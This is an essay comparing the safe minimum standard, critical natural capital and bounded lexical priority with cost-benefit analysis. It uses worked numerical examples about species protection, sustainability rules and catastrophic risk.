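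The model supplies the cost limit that Bishop left open. The yearly cost of the cuts must be no more than A minus the other term in the formula. With λ1 at 0.01 and A at $0.8 million, the limit is $0.5 million, exactly what the cuts cost. But this is an ordinary cost-benefit limit. The regulator gives the lake no priority over other goods, and she keeps to the standard because every unit beyond it costs more than it saves.

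Another way to give catastrophes extra importance is to change the theory of rational choice. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) proves that the usual axioms, which lead to maximising expected utility, are insensitive to very unlikely events, and replaces them with axioms that require sensitivity to both likely and unlikely events. Anyone who accepts the new axioms must maximise a weighted average of expected utility and a measure that reflects the desire to avoid rare disasters. This gives a rare disaster more weight than its probability alone would justify. But because the two are averaged, a large enough ordinary gain can still make up for a worse score on the disaster measure. The axioms also do not set a floor or a K.

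### The value of waiting

Most economists who want to protect a valley would use quasi-option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open while information arrives, which Arrow and Fisher analysed in 1974. It can justify caution within an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so they would not need a safe minimum standard.

Suppose that drilling is worth $40 million today, and that there is a 10 percent chance the valley's species is medically vital. Losing a vital species would cost $300 million in today's money. If the government must make a permanent choice now, drilling has an expected value of 40 − 30, or $10 million, and leaving the valley alone is worth zero, so the government drills.

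Now suppose biologists will find out in ten years whether the species is vital. The delay will reduce the oil's value to $30 million in today's money. The government will then drill only if the species is not vital, which has a 90 percent chance. Waiting is therefore worth $27 million on average, more than the $10 million from drilling at once.

Without the biologists, waiting would be worth nothing, because drilling in ten years would bring $30 million and an expected loss of the same size. The whole $27 million is therefore quasi-option value, which exists because drilling is irreversible, while a valley left alone can still be drilled later. An analyst who left this value out would destroy the species for $10 million. A society that included it would look to outsiders as if it were following the safe minimum standard.

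In practice, quasi-option value and the safe minimum standard can lead to different decisions. Quasi-option value depends on expecting to learn something, so it disappears if the biologists will know no more in ten years than they do today. It is also only one item in the cost-benefit calculation, so a field worth $400 million would outweigh it. Bishop and Scott would add that nobody can calculate the value of unknown discoveries. But a defender of cost-benefit analysis can say, without an exact figure, that analysts have been leaving out something large and positive.

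The economist Rolfe (1994) suspected that the standard did little more than correct such omissions. He was answering Randall, who had compared it to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast. Ulysses knew the sirens' song would tempt him onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him up beforehand. In the same way, a society that adopts the standard keeps itself from trading away species for short-term gains it would regret.

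Rolfe distinguished two reasons for committing to a rigid rule. If people know extinction is bad but are too short-sighted to act on it, a rigid rule makes sense because its benefits exceed its costs, so a cost-benefit analysis would justify adopting it. If people don't know whether a particular extinction would be bad, a rigid rule is harder to defend because it makes new information worthless. Even if a botanist discovered that the valley's species was thriving in fifty other places, the decision to protect it there could not change.

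Bishop's escape clause relaxes the standard when costs are high, but not when there is good news about the species. Rolfe (1995), in *Ulysses Revisited*, justified using the standard as a flag for closer study because the better decisions are worth more than the extra work. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* similarly lists "safety first" and "precaution" among the principles that analysts can use within cost-benefit analysis.

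Rolfe's argument succeeds against anyone who already thinks that total costs and benefits should settle the matter. It does not show that people living a century from now, or the species itself, have no claim beyond what today's public would pay. Cost-benefit analysis, as Rolfe describes it, counts only human preferences and accepts the existing distribution of wealth. Randall's case for the standard did not depend on either assumption.

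### Agreement without a shared theory

Randall argued in 1991 that three major moral traditions could each support using cost-benefit analysis for ordinary decisions, with the safe minimum standard as a constraint on it. Rolfe's paper describes this argument and then criticises it.

People who judge policies by their consequences for human welfare value species for their usefulness and usually favour adding up costs and benefits. But they have reason to distrust the result when an analyst approves projects one at a time. Paul and Anne Ehrlich described a man who pops rivets out of an aeroplane's wing and points out that no plane has crashed yet. Each rivet may be worth selling, but nobody knows which one will bring down the plane. A constraint on the whole series of projects can prevent a disaster that separate calculations would miss.

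Contractarians ask which rules people would agree to from a fair starting point. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Bryan Norton, the parties to the contract do not know which generation, or even which species, they represent. None would risk being the one whose existence ends, so they would probably write some protection against extinction into the constitution. For ordinary decisions under that constitution, they might accept cost-benefit analysis as second best to unanimous consent, which a society cannot get for every road or other public project.

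Other people think that humans have a duty to preserve nature regardless of its value to humans. They also recognise duties to other people, including a duty not to ruin their lives, so they can reasonably require substantial but not unlimited sacrifices for a species. This limit is part of their moral view, whereas a utilitarian would accept it because of how the costs and benefits add up.

Farmer and Randall developed this line in 1998, in reply to the charge that the standard is inconsistent. A government that maximises net benefits in most decisions but not past a threshold seems to be pursuing two different aims. They granted that no "single direct objective statement" (quoted by Margolis and Nævdal) could produce both the standard and the policy it interrupts. But according to Margolis and Nævdal, Farmer and Randall showed that the standard is a common feature of agreements negotiated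 among citizens with varying moral positions.

On this view, we should expect consistency from each citizen's reasons but not from the agreement they reach together. Two countries can rationally sign the same fishing treaty, one to protect its fleet and the other to protect its whales. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since it explains how a reasonable society could adopt a rule that no single theory would produce.

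Rolfe's main objection to Randall is that his approach doesn't explain where the cost limit should be. Rolfe wrote that the standard could not be put into practice until someone defined "unbearable costs", and that Randall's approach implied the definition would be the same for everyone. There is little reason to expect everyone to share a definition. Suppose three commission members must decide about the valley. The utilitarian would protect the birds at any cost up to $60 million, the contractarian up to $150 million, and the member who believes in a duty to nature up to $400 million. If protection costs $25 million, as in the original example, all three vote for it. If it costs $385 million, two vote to drill. The members agree most easily when protection is cheap, but the escape clause is meant for expensive cases, where they disagree about the limit.

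Cases where protection is cheap still matter, because there may be many of them. The commission can then agree to protection without settling its members' philosophical differences. That agreement can change the decision, since a cost-benefit analyst might have recommended drilling in some of these cases.

*Making Sense of Sustainability* (Randall 1994) partly explains why the standard has a cost limit. Randall argued that no contract could bind a generation to the standard for the benefit of distant descendants, so a society can only commit itself for ethical reasons. He also found little basis in ethical theory for obliging a whole society to sacrifice itself for future ones, though many theories require this of individuals in some circumstances. If he is right, there is a moral basis for the exception in extreme cases, where people may use what they need to avoid severe deprivation, whatever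 this does to the resource.

An island that lives on fish illustrates the consequence. In a bad year, a stock of 1,000 tonnes left in the sea at the end of the season breeds back to only 1,000, and a smaller one shrinks. A stock of 1,500 breeds back to 1,900, so the islanders can catch 400 tonnes, the least they can live on, and leave 1,500 again. A standard of 1,000 tonnes would save the fish but leave the islanders with nothing to eat in a bad year. Randall calls this a standard of preservation and recommends a standard of conservation, which here is 1,500 tonnes.

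A generation that starts the season with 1,200 tonnes must either go hungry or catch the 400 tonnes it needs, which leaves only 800 and starts the stock's collapse. Randall thinks such a generation will catch the fish, and that the purpose of the higher standard is to keep any generation from facing this choice. He recommends starting conservation early, while the sacrifices are small. Ciriacy-Wantrup also expected protection to cost little if it began in time, and Randall's argument adds a moral reason for starting early to this economic one.

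Randall's limit is far above anything Bishop had in mind for the condor. Neither three million nor three billion dollars a year would have deprived Americans of anything they needed. If only severe deprivation counts as intolerable, a rich country would almost never use the escape clause. Many people who support the standard probably want a much lower limit, but Randall's argument does not establish one.

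Bryan Norton and Michael Toman proposed dividing decisions into two tiers. As Seidl and Tisdell describe it, the upper tier covers decisions about the general framework of social life and human development, and the lower tier covers day-to-day choices. The tiers use different procedures. A society would set a safe minimum standard in the upper tier, perhaps after a public debate, and then use economic methods in the lower tier to find the cheapest way of meeting it. Ciriacy-Wantrup made a similar division when he called for meeting the standard at the lowest total cost.

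The scheme helps with the charge of inconsistency, because a family may also choose where to live by one method and what to have for dinner by another. But someone still has to assign each decision to a tier. Margolis and Nævdal describe a gradual boundary, with cost-benefit reasoning giving way to a more conservationist approach as irreversibility and justice matter more. Seidl and Tisdell describe a strict separation, in which lower-tier activities may not overrule the upper tier. An oil company that found a much larger field under the valley could not reopen the question merely by showing what the oil was worth. A society that wants an escape clause has to write it into the upper tier in advance, including who may use it and at what cost.

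## What is critical natural capital, and how firm is its protection?

The upper tier that Norton and Toman proposed contains nothing until a society decides what belongs in it. The economist Robert Solow thought that no particular part of nature belonged there. DesRoches (2020), in *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital*, quotes his claim that "we do not owe the future any particular thing". In *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, Solow wrote that if sustainability is more than a slogan, it must mean preserving productive capacity for the indefinite future.

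Productive capacity depends on capital, which in this debate includes machines and buildings, knowledge and skills, and nature. Weak sustainability is the duty to pass on an undiminished total stock of capital. A government with only this duty could lease the condor's valley for oil and let the birds die out, if it invested enough of the proceeds in schools or railways to make up for the loss.

Randall (2020) gives a good reason for this view in *On Intergenerational Commitment, Weak Sustainability, and Safety*. Nobody can predict what technology people will have in a century or what they will want, so general wealth may serve them better than specific items we choose for them. Weak sustainability is also measurable, at least roughly. The World Bank and the UN Environment Programme publish wealth accounts for more than 200 countries, although Randall thinks their figures for environmental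 damage are still implausibly small.

Critical natural capital is the main counterexample to the view that we owe the future no particular thing. If people need some natural functions that nothing else can provide, then we owe the future those functions.

### Substitutes or complements

Herman Daly, one of the founders of ecological economics, thought weak and strong sustainability differed over whether natural and manufactured capital are substitutes or complements. A country that has cut down its forests does not get more planks by building more sawmills. In *A Framework for the practical application of the concepts of critical natural capital*, Ekins, Simon and colleagues (2003) add that manufactured capital can never completely replace nature because people make it out of natural capital.

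Strong sustainability is the duty to pass on undiminished natural capital in its own right. The economist Wilfred Beckerman attacked it in the 1990s. According to Daly, Beckerman took it to mean that no species could be allowed to go extinct and nobody could mine a non-renewable resource, however many people were starving. Daly agreed that this version was absurd and called it "absurdly strong sustainability".

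In *How Would you Like your 'Sustainability,' Sir?*, Beckerman (1995) replied that Daly and Michael Jacobs had accepted his criticisms of the weak version and were defending the strong one by claiming that the two kinds of capital were complements. He thought markets would deal with scarcity. As a resource runs short, its price rises, and people use less of it and look for substitutes. This works fairly well for copper or timber, which have owners who charge for them. But nobody charges for the ozone layer, so no price rises when it thins.

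Ekins and colleagues also defend strong sustainability as a starting assumption. An analyst who starts by valuing every kind of capital in money has already assumed that they can replace one another, so her figures cannot test that assumption. If she keeps natural capital separate, she can study each function and drop the separation where she finds a good substitute. This is a sensible way to do research, but it does not show which assumption a government should act on in the meantime, because treating something as irreplaceable also costs money. Randall points out that this will leave people poorer if the pessimists are wrong about substitutes.

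### Three rules about what may not fall

The debate has produced three constraints. In the table, M is the value of manufactured and human capital, N is the value of natural capital, and c_i is the physical amount of critical asset i. Each constraint compares year t with the next year.

| Rule | Condition | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital must not fall | M(t+1) + N(t+1) ≥ M(t) + N(t) | money |
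| Natural capital must not fall | N(t+1) ≥ N(t) | money |
| No critical asset may fall | c_i(t+1) ≥ c_i(t) for every i | hectares, tonnes and so on |

Suppose a country has $100 billion of manufactured and human capital and $60 billion of natural capital. A developer wants to fill in a wetland worth $5 billion and build a port worth $8 billion. Total capital would rise to $163 billion, so the total-capital rule allows the port. Natural capital would fall to $55 billion, so the natural-capital rule forbids it, unless the developer also plants woodland worth $5 billion. If the wetland is the only thing that can clean a city's drinking water, the critical-asset rule forbids the port even with the woodland, because the woodland would not clean the water.

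David Pearce and his colleagues, who did much to popularise the natural-capital rule in *Blueprint for a Green Economy* (1989), proposed combining it with limits on critical assets, which would be stricter than the limits alone. But Özkaynak, Devine and Rigby (2004), in *Operationalising Strong Sustainability*, found that economists in this tradition had come to focus on the money value of nature as a whole and rarely discussed critical assets. One proposal from this tradition was to approve every project with a net benefit, as long as the environmental damage from all projects together added up to zero or less. Under that rule, the port could go ahead if the government paired it with a project that restored nature elsewhere.

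Holland (1994), in *Natural Capital*, argued that the natural-capital rule becomes the same as the total-capital rule when people measure nature by its economic value. That value depends on man-made technology. If chemists find a way to double the value of each hectare of forest, a country can clear half of its forest and still report constant natural capital. Holland's own example is a road through a wilderness, which may count as an increase in natural capital because it makes the land useful to people.

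Özkaynak and colleagues add that the value depends on who has money. People's willingness to pay for a clean lake rises with their income, so a change in the distribution of income can change the lake's measured value even if the water stays the same. These are strong objections to rules that measure nature in money, but the critical-asset rule avoids them by counting hectares or tonnes.

The concept of critical natural capital is still open to an objection from the philosopher John O'Neill, in *Life Beyond Capital*. He thinks the word "capital" encourages people to value a wood or a river only for the services it provides, so that any other wood with the same services would do. He illustrates this with a joke about the actress Zsa Zsa Gabor, who claims to keep her husband young and healthy by getting a new one every five years. A planner who replaces an old wood with a new one of the same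 type has preserved woodland in roughly the same sense.

O'Neill points out that strong sustainability allows such replacements because it limits only swaps between nature and man-made goods. He quotes a villager from India's Narmada valley, where a planned dam threatened people's land. The villager asked what price the state put on the river, the gods and the villagers' way of life. A society that protected every place that mattered to someone in this way would have a very long list of critical assets.

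### Measuring the gap

Ekins and colleagues developed their method for an EU-funded project on critical natural capital. The method starts with the characteristics of an ecosystem and ends with a measure of how far the ecosystem is from a sustainable state.

1. The analyst records the characteristics of the air, water, land and habitats, such as rainfall, the flow of a river or the texture of soil.
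2. She works out which functions depend on them. Sources supply resources, sinks absorb waste, life-support functions keep ecosystems working, and the remaining functions serve human health and welfare, for example through recreation.
3. She asks which functions are critical, meaning that nothing else could provide them, that their loss would be irreversible, and that it would risk what Ciriacy-Wantrup called "immoderate losses".
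4. For each critical function, she sets a sustainability standard, the minimum condition that lets the function continue.
5. She subtracts the present state from the standard. The difference is the sustainability gap.

The standards come from seven principles. For example, harvests of renewable resources should not exceed regrowth, and pollution should not exceed what air, soil and water can absorb. Scientists can set most of these standards, but judging which landscapes are special enough to preserve is more subjective. For that, Ekins and colleagues use criteria such as rarity and historical continuity.

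Climate regulation illustrates how the steps fit together. The characteristic is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and the function is life support. Climate regulation passes the tests in the third step because no machine can replace the atmosphere, climate change may be irreversible, and the losses could be enormous.

An analyst could use as a standard the planetary boundaries that Johan Rockström and his colleagues proposed in 2009. These are limits on large-scale changes to the planet, meant to keep humanity within the fairly stable conditions of the past 12,000 years or so. The boundary for carbon dioxide was 350 parts per million, and the concentration at the time was 387, so the gap was 37 parts per million. The boundary allowed a rise of 70 from the pre-industrial level of 280, but people had already caused a rise of 107. The gap has widened since, because the concentration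 has kept rising.

DesRoches reproduces the figures from 2009, from which an analyst can calculate other gaps in the same way.

| Process | Boundary proposed in 2009 | State at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air | at most 350 parts per million | 387 | 37 |
| Extinctions per million species per year | at most 10 | more than 100 | more than 90 |
| Nitrogen taken from the air for human use | at most 35 million tonnes a year | 121 million | 86 million |
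| Ozone in the stratosphere | at least 276 Dobson units | 283 | none |
| Fresh water used by people | at most 4,000 cubic kilometres a year | 2,600 | none |
| Land under crops | at most 15 percent | 11.7 percent | none |

These standards can describe either the state of nature, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, or the pressure on it, such as the nitrogen that industry and farming take each year. A global figure can also hide local shortages. In 2009 the world had 1,400 cubic kilometres of fresh water to spare, but some places were still short of it. Ekins and colleagues therefore expect some standards to be global and others to apply to a single lake or forest. *Identifying critical natural capital* (Ekins, Folke and De Groot, 2003) lists the project's national case studies, which include rivers in Britain, forests in Germany and air quality in Italy.

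Ekins and colleagues also propose a monetary gap, the least it would cost to close the physical gap with existing technology. If farmers and factories could avoid a tonne of nitrogen for an average of $500, an invented figure, closing the gap of 86 million tonnes would cost $43 billion a year. Because the costs are all in money, an analyst can add them up for each country and divide by national income to compare countries.

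The total measures the cost of repair, not what nature is worth, so it doesn't depend on what people would pay for a clean lake. But it covers only gaps that someone could still close, which is a serious weakness. Suppose restoring a polluted lake would cost $2 billion. If the lake deteriorates until no treatment can restore it, the $2 billion drops out of the total, and the country appears closer to sustainability because it has lost the lake for good. The physical gap would still record the loss, so anyone using the monetary figure should publish both.

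### How much of nature is critical?

The critical-asset rule is only as useful as its list of critical assets, and economists disagree about what belongs on it. Ekins, Folke and De Groot report that a natural asset can count as critical because it is important to society, under threat, or both. If a wetland were listed only because it was under threat, successfully protecting it would take it off the list.

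Ekins and colleagues think every function that regulates natural systems is probably critical, because nobody knows how these systems would work if those functions were damaged. They expect ecosystems to contain redundant species, perhaps many, but say nobody can tell beforehand which ones they are. They conclude that scientists should be very cautious about calling anything non-critical. If scientists followed this advice, the list of critical natural capital could include nearly everything, and the critical-asset rule would come close to the "absurdly strong" version that Daly rejected.

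If lack of a substitute were the only test, the list of critical natural capital would be too long. Holland observed that nothing can replace the smallpox virus, which nobody wants to preserve for human benefit, or some old buildings, which are not part of nature. The tests that Ekins and colleagues apply exclude smallpox, since its loss harms nobody. They are less helpful for the thousands of obscure insects that may or may not matter.

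DesRoches tried to make the concept more precise. He found that some definitions cover whatever people need to survive, while others cover whatever people value highly or hold sacred. He thought the survival-based definitions left out the value judgments needed for making decisions, and the value-based ones included too much. In his own account, an environmental condition is basic for a group if damaging it beyond a critical threshold, with everything else held fixed, would create a real chance that some members would die.

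Under this definition, what counts as a basic condition depends on the available technology. Water is a basic condition today because nothing else does its job in the body. If chemists invented a synthetic molecule that did the same job, as DesRoches imagines, water would no longer be a basic condition for people who could get the molecule. The definition also makes clear what counts as a substitute, which earlier writers had left vague.

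What counts as critical also depends on the group. Randall argues that large and varied societies, and those open to trade, need less protection for any one resource, because they can live off their savings or buy what they lack elsewhere. A fishery may be essential to an isolated village but not to a country that can send the village food when the fish fail. The world as a whole has no outside source of help if the climate or the ozone layer fails. This supports a short list of critical natural capital made up mainly of global functions, although Randall adds that the world can still do a great deal to manage its risks internally.

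A short list of critical natural capital would leave out the species that Bishop wrote about, such as the condor, because no one would die if it disappeared. DesRoches uses the planetary boundaries as his examples of critical natural capital, and the boundary for biodiversity limits the rate of extinction without protecting any particular species. If the world has 10 million species, a limit of 10 extinctions per million species per year allows 100 extinctions every year, and the condor could be one of them. Protecting the condor requires either a wider definition of critical natural capital or a rule such as the safe minimum standard.

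### Is the protection absolute?

As stated in the table, the critical-asset rule would not allow a critical asset to fall for any amount of money or hardship. Ekins and colleagues sometimes write in equally absolute terms. One of their principles is that "critical ecosystems and ecological features must be absolutely protected". Another is that people should give up technologies that threaten serious and lasting damage, whatever the level of risk.

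DesRoches takes the first of these as an endorsement of infinite value, but this is hard to reconcile with how Ekins and colleagues end their paper. They write that how much priority to give environmental sustainability is a political choice, and that policymakers may well trade it off against other aims. They want governments to measure the gaps so that everyone can see and debate such trade-offs. The principles therefore define what a sustainable society would do, but don't require governments to achieve sustainability regardless of what they must give up.

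Ekins and colleagues present Ciriacy-Wantrup's safe minimum standard as a forerunner of their own approach, but they leave out Bishop's exception for cases where the costs of protecting nature are unacceptably large. They write that the standard aims to avoid "intolerable costs", but from the context they seem to mean the costs of damaging nature.

Other economists allow exceptions more openly. According to Özkaynak and colleagues, Pearce acknowledged that damage beyond a threshold could set off further changes in an ecosystem, but he thought people would in effect weigh these consequences against the cost of preventing them. He therefore saw the decision as a question of valuation and allowed trade-offs beyond the threshold, where the critical-asset rule forbids them.

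Randall recommends a compromise that he calls "WS-plus", short for weak sustainability plus a few critical resources. Each generation would pass on undiminished total wealth, including adequate stocks of the few truly critical natural resources. He thinks strict protection makes sense only against daunting threats. To judge whether a threat is serious enough, he would consider the evidence for it, the harm in the worst case and how well the best available remedy would work. He also wants any strict limits to stay open to revision.

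Randall counts the safe minimum standard as a form of strong sustainability, and it does protect particular resources. But Bishop's exception makes it weaker than the critical-asset rule, because a high enough cost can suspend it. It is still stronger than weak sustainability, under which a government may destroy any resource once it has invested enough in something else.

Poverty is the hardest case for a rule without exceptions. Daly dismissed the idea of leaving every mineral in the ground while people starve, but protecting fewer assets does not settle what to do when hungry people need one of them. Pearce and his colleagues argued that conservation tends to help the poor, because they depend most directly on natural resources for their living. Holland found this the most persuasive of their reasons for protecting natural capital.

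The argument is convincing when outsiders use up a resource, as when a foreign fleet empties a village's fishing grounds. It does not help in a case like Randall's island, where the people who depend on the fish must eat the breeding stock or starve. His later paper adds a reason to let them eat it, which is that a generation that dies out leaves nothing to anyone. He expects luckier generations to leave more in return, and thinks a society should compensate people it asks to make sacrifices for sustainability.

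Some writers express absolute protection by giving critical natural capital infinite value, which creates a problem even when no one is poor. DesRoches points out that if crossing the climate boundary is infinitely bad, then a carbon dioxide concentration of 351 parts per million is as bad as one of 551. A government that had already crossed the boundary would have no reason to prevent further increases.

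DesRoches proposes that critical natural capital should have infinite value only relative to certain other outcomes. A government could regard saving half of the ozone layer as infinitely better than losing all of it, but saving the whole layer as only finitely better than saving half. It would then always have a reason to save more, but it would refuse to risk the half it had to restore the rest, however small the chance of losing everything.

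## How does a bounded priority behave compared with a strict one?

DesRoches's government would never risk what remained of the ozone layer, whereas one that followed Bishop would accept some risk once safety became expensive enough. To compare the two, suppose a country is choosing how to run a new industry that could cause a catastrophe. The figures are invented and in billions of dollars.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Output | Net value if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 | Net value at 5,000 | Net value at 20,000 |
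|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0.1% | 112 | 111 | 107 | 92 |
| C | 1% | 130 | 120 | 80 | −70 |

Write p(x) for the chance of catastrophe under option x, and y(x) for its output.

**Strict lexical priority** selects x over z if p(x) < p(z), or if p(x) = p(z) and y(x) > y(z). Stefánsson (2024) states essentially this rule in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. Here it selects A.

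Under **cost-benefit analysis**, the best option is the one with the largest y(x) − p(x)·V, where V is the monetary loss from a catastrophe. The last three columns of the table give the results. C is best when V is below 2,000, B when it is between 2,000 and 12,000, and A when it is above 12,000.

The cost of an option x is c(x) = y* − y(x), where y(x) is its output and y* is the largest output of any available option. Under bounded lexical priority, a decision-maker chooses the safest option if it costs no more than K. Otherwise, the escape clause applies and the decision-maker uses the fallback rule.

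With K at 20, the government rejects A, which costs 30. If the fallback is the least risky option within the limit, it chooses B, which costs 18. If the fallback is cost-benefit analysis, it chooses C when V is 1,000. As in the condor's valley, the choice depends on the fallback as much as on K.

In law, Keating (2018) draws a similar distinction between safe, feasible and cost-justified precaution in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* Feasible precaution broadly means reducing a risk as far as an activity can bear. It resembles a bounded priority that requires the lowest risk achievable within the cost limit when the full standard cannot be met.

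### A reckless option

Adding option D, which has a 50 percent chance of catastrophe and an output of 150, changes which option one of the rules selects, even though none of them selects D.

| Rule | Choice from A, B and C | Choice once D is on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict lexical priority | A | A |
| Cost-benefit analysis, V = 1,000 | C | C |
| Cost-benefit analysis, V = 5,000 | B | B |
| Cost-benefit analysis, V = 20,000 | A | A |
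| Bounded, K = 20, then least risk within the limit | B | C |
| Bounded, K = 20, then cost-benefit analysis at V = 1,000 | C | C |

D raises the largest output on offer from 130 to 150, so B now costs 38 and C costs 20. C becomes the least risky option within the limit, so the government accepts ten times the risk because of a plan that nobody would carry out. If D produced 151, C would cost 21, which is over the limit, and the government would have to choose D.

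Under this fallback, avoiding costs above the limit becomes a strict priority. The government will do anything to avoid a cost above 20, including accepting a 50% chance of catastrophe. Anyone who wanted a bounded priority because strict ones are fanatical should find this troubling.

Measuring cost against the best available option can also make choices cyclical. When the government has only two options, it chooses A over B, at a cost of 12, and B over C, at a cost of 18. But it chooses C over A, because A would cost 30. A government that started with C would pay a small fee to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to get C back.

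In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported circles like this among people choosing between gambles. Some of them took the larger prize when the chances of winning were nearly equal, but the better chance when the difference was large. Similarly, the bounded rule picks the safer option when the difference in cost is 20 or less, and the cheaper option when it is larger.

A fixed baseline removes this dependence when the fallback is the least risk within the limit. Suppose the government always measures cost from 130, whatever the other options are. B then costs 18 with or without D, and the government chooses it in both cases. The circle also disappears, because the options now have one order, with B first, then C, D and A.

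But D still ranks above A, so if those were the only two options, the government would choose a 50 percent chance of catastrophe over an output of 100. With a fixed baseline of 130 and a K of 20, the rule in effect requires an output of at least 110, which A doesn't reach. A baseline of 150 and a K of 40 would give the same floor, so the baseline and K have to be argued for together. This kind of floor is close to Griffin's discontinuity, which depends on how much people have left.

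The government could exclude D by refusing any option with more than, say, a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. That would solve the problem, but it would also bring back a strict priority for avoiding the largest dangers, with no exception for intolerable costs.

If the government falls back on cost-benefit analysis, it avoids D, whose net value at V = 1,000 is −350. But adding a perfectly safe option that the government can't afford can still lead it to take more risk, and a fixed baseline does not prevent this. If only B and C are on offer, the government chooses B, the safer option, which costs 18. If A is also on offer, the safest option costs 30, so the escape clause applies and the cost-benefit calculation selects C, which is riskier than B.

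### Many decisions

O'Connell's objection to Bishop, that there were many species besides the condor, applies to any limit on the cost of a single decision. A government that chose A over B ten times would pay 12 each time, within the limit, but 120 in all. It could limit the total instead, but the result would then depend on the order of the decisions. With a total limit of 100, it could protect the first eight cases but would have only 4 left for the ninth, even if the ninth was the most dangerous.

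The risks from exemptions also add up. Suppose the government rejects the safest option as too expensive a hundred times, accepting a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each time. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. After a thousand exemptions, it is about 63 percent. No single decision looks reckless, because the safest option exceeded the cost limit each time.

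In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) makes the same kind of accumulation argument against strict priorities that ignore risks below some threshold. His principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", is that if each of two actions is appropriate whether or not you take the other, then taking both should be appropriate. A risk threshold violates this principle because two risks just below the threshold add up to one above it.

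The bounded rule breaks the principle because costs add up across firms. If a hundred firms each ask separately to use B instead of A, the government refuses every request, because safety costs only 12 per firm. If the firms apply together, safety costs 1,200 and the escape clause applies to all of them. An industry that wanted exemptions would therefore try to have its cases decided together, while its opponents would want them decided one by one.

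One remedy is a cap on the total risk. A government with a cap of 1 percent could grant ten exemptions at 0.1 percent each but would have to refuse an eleventh. Huemer considers this kind of remedy for criminal trials, where almost any system will sometimes punish an innocent person. With a cap on the total risk of doing so, each conviction would use up some of the allowed risk, and later juries would need ever stronger evidence. It seems absurd that a defendant's fate should depend on how many people other juries have convicted.

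The objection is weaker for a catastrophe that would affect everyone. Each defendant has a claim to be judged on the evidence in his own case, but the members of a society share one total risk of catastrophe and have good reason to care about its size. Some unfairness remains, because the first ten firms get an exemption and the eleventh does not, even though it may have a better case. The government could auction the exemptions, which would at least give them to the firms that gain most from them.

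A government that relies on cost-benefit analysis has less of this trouble. If it values a catastrophe at 5,000, each move from A to B gains 12 and adds an expected loss of 5. A hundred moves gain 1,200 and add an expected loss of about 476. The analysis therefore favors the moves whether there is one or a hundred, as long as a catastrophe does not also wipe out the other gains.

### Is the limit a high price in disguise?

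When the outcomes are certain, as in the condor's valley, an escape clause gives the same answer as adding K to the value of what is protected. If the clause also amounts to a high price under uncertainty, a government could simply state that price. Dividing K by the reduction in risk that it buys tests whether the two are equivalent.

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Most the government will pay | Implied value of avoiding a catastrophe |
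|---|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 20 | 40 |
| 1 percentage point | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 20 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 20 | 2,000,000 |

No single price per catastrophe avoided produces these results. The government will pay a higher price to remove tiny risks than to remove large ones, which is the reverse of what most people would want. The running example contains the same inconsistency. Choosing A over B means paying 12 to remove a 0.1 percent risk, or 12,000 per catastrophe avoided. Choosing C over A means refusing to pay 30 to remove a 1 percent risk, which is only 3,000 per catastrophe avoided.

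The inconsistency disappears if the limit grows in proportion to the reduction in risk, for example if it is 50 for a reduction of 1 percentage point and 5 for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. The government would then pay up to 5,000 per expected catastrophe prevented in every case. But this rule is cost-benefit analysis with V = 5,000, and it no longer gives priority to preventing catastrophe. Huemer recommends this approach. He says that if certainly causing some harm would give us a reason of weight W against an action, then a probability p of causing it gives us a reason of weight p × W. A high enough W can still make the harm very hard to justify.

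Anyone who has reliable probabilities should probably follow Huemer. A bounded priority with a fixed limit is most defensible when nobody has them. A government that doesn't know how much an option reduces risk can't fill in the table or use a price per catastrophe. To apply the bounded rule, it needs to know only which option is safer and what that option costs, and it may be able to find out both without knowing how much safer the option is.

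The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches similarly argue in favour of strict priority, saying that a lexical rule can represent the right precautionary choice when probabilities and values are too vague for standard decision theory. Stefánsson accepts that such a rule may work better in practice than trying to calculate expected values, but he does not believe that preventing a catastrophe really has unlimited priority.

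This defence is only partial. People who cannot estimate a risk precisely can often still tell a one-in-ten chance from a one-in-a-million chance, and a rule that allows the same spending on both ignores that knowledge. A government could use some of it by setting a separate spending limit for each of a few broad classes of danger, though this would produce some odd results at the boundaries between classes.

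### When every option carries some risk

Strict priority has no baseline or limit, so it avoids the problems that come with them. It also looks reasonable in the first table, because A carries no risk and still produces 100, but real options seldom produce that much without risk.

Suppose A has a 0.001 percent chance of catastrophe, and a new option, E, has a 0.0009 percent chance but an output of only 5. A government with a strict priority must choose E, giving up 95 percent of the output to reduce the risk by one in a million. Two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so under a strict priority the lower-priority aim rarely if ever affects a decision. With a bounded priority and K at 20, measured from A's output, the government would keep A because the loss from choosing E exceeds K.

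Stefánsson's example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. Before it started up in 2008, a few critics, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's own review found no danger, and courts dismissed the lawsuits. Stefánsson thinks that CERN was right to go ahead, but also that nobody could justifiably be 100 percent certain that Rössler was wrong. If Rössler's argument raised the probability of disaster at all, a strict priority would have required CERN to abandon the experiment, whatever physicists could have learned from it.

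Huemer divides the possible responses by how much risk they tolerate. If no risk is acceptable, a person with an absolute duty to keep promises can hardly do anything, since almost any action might break a promise he has forgotten. If the priority applies only when the harm is certain, it hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to ignore risks below a threshold.

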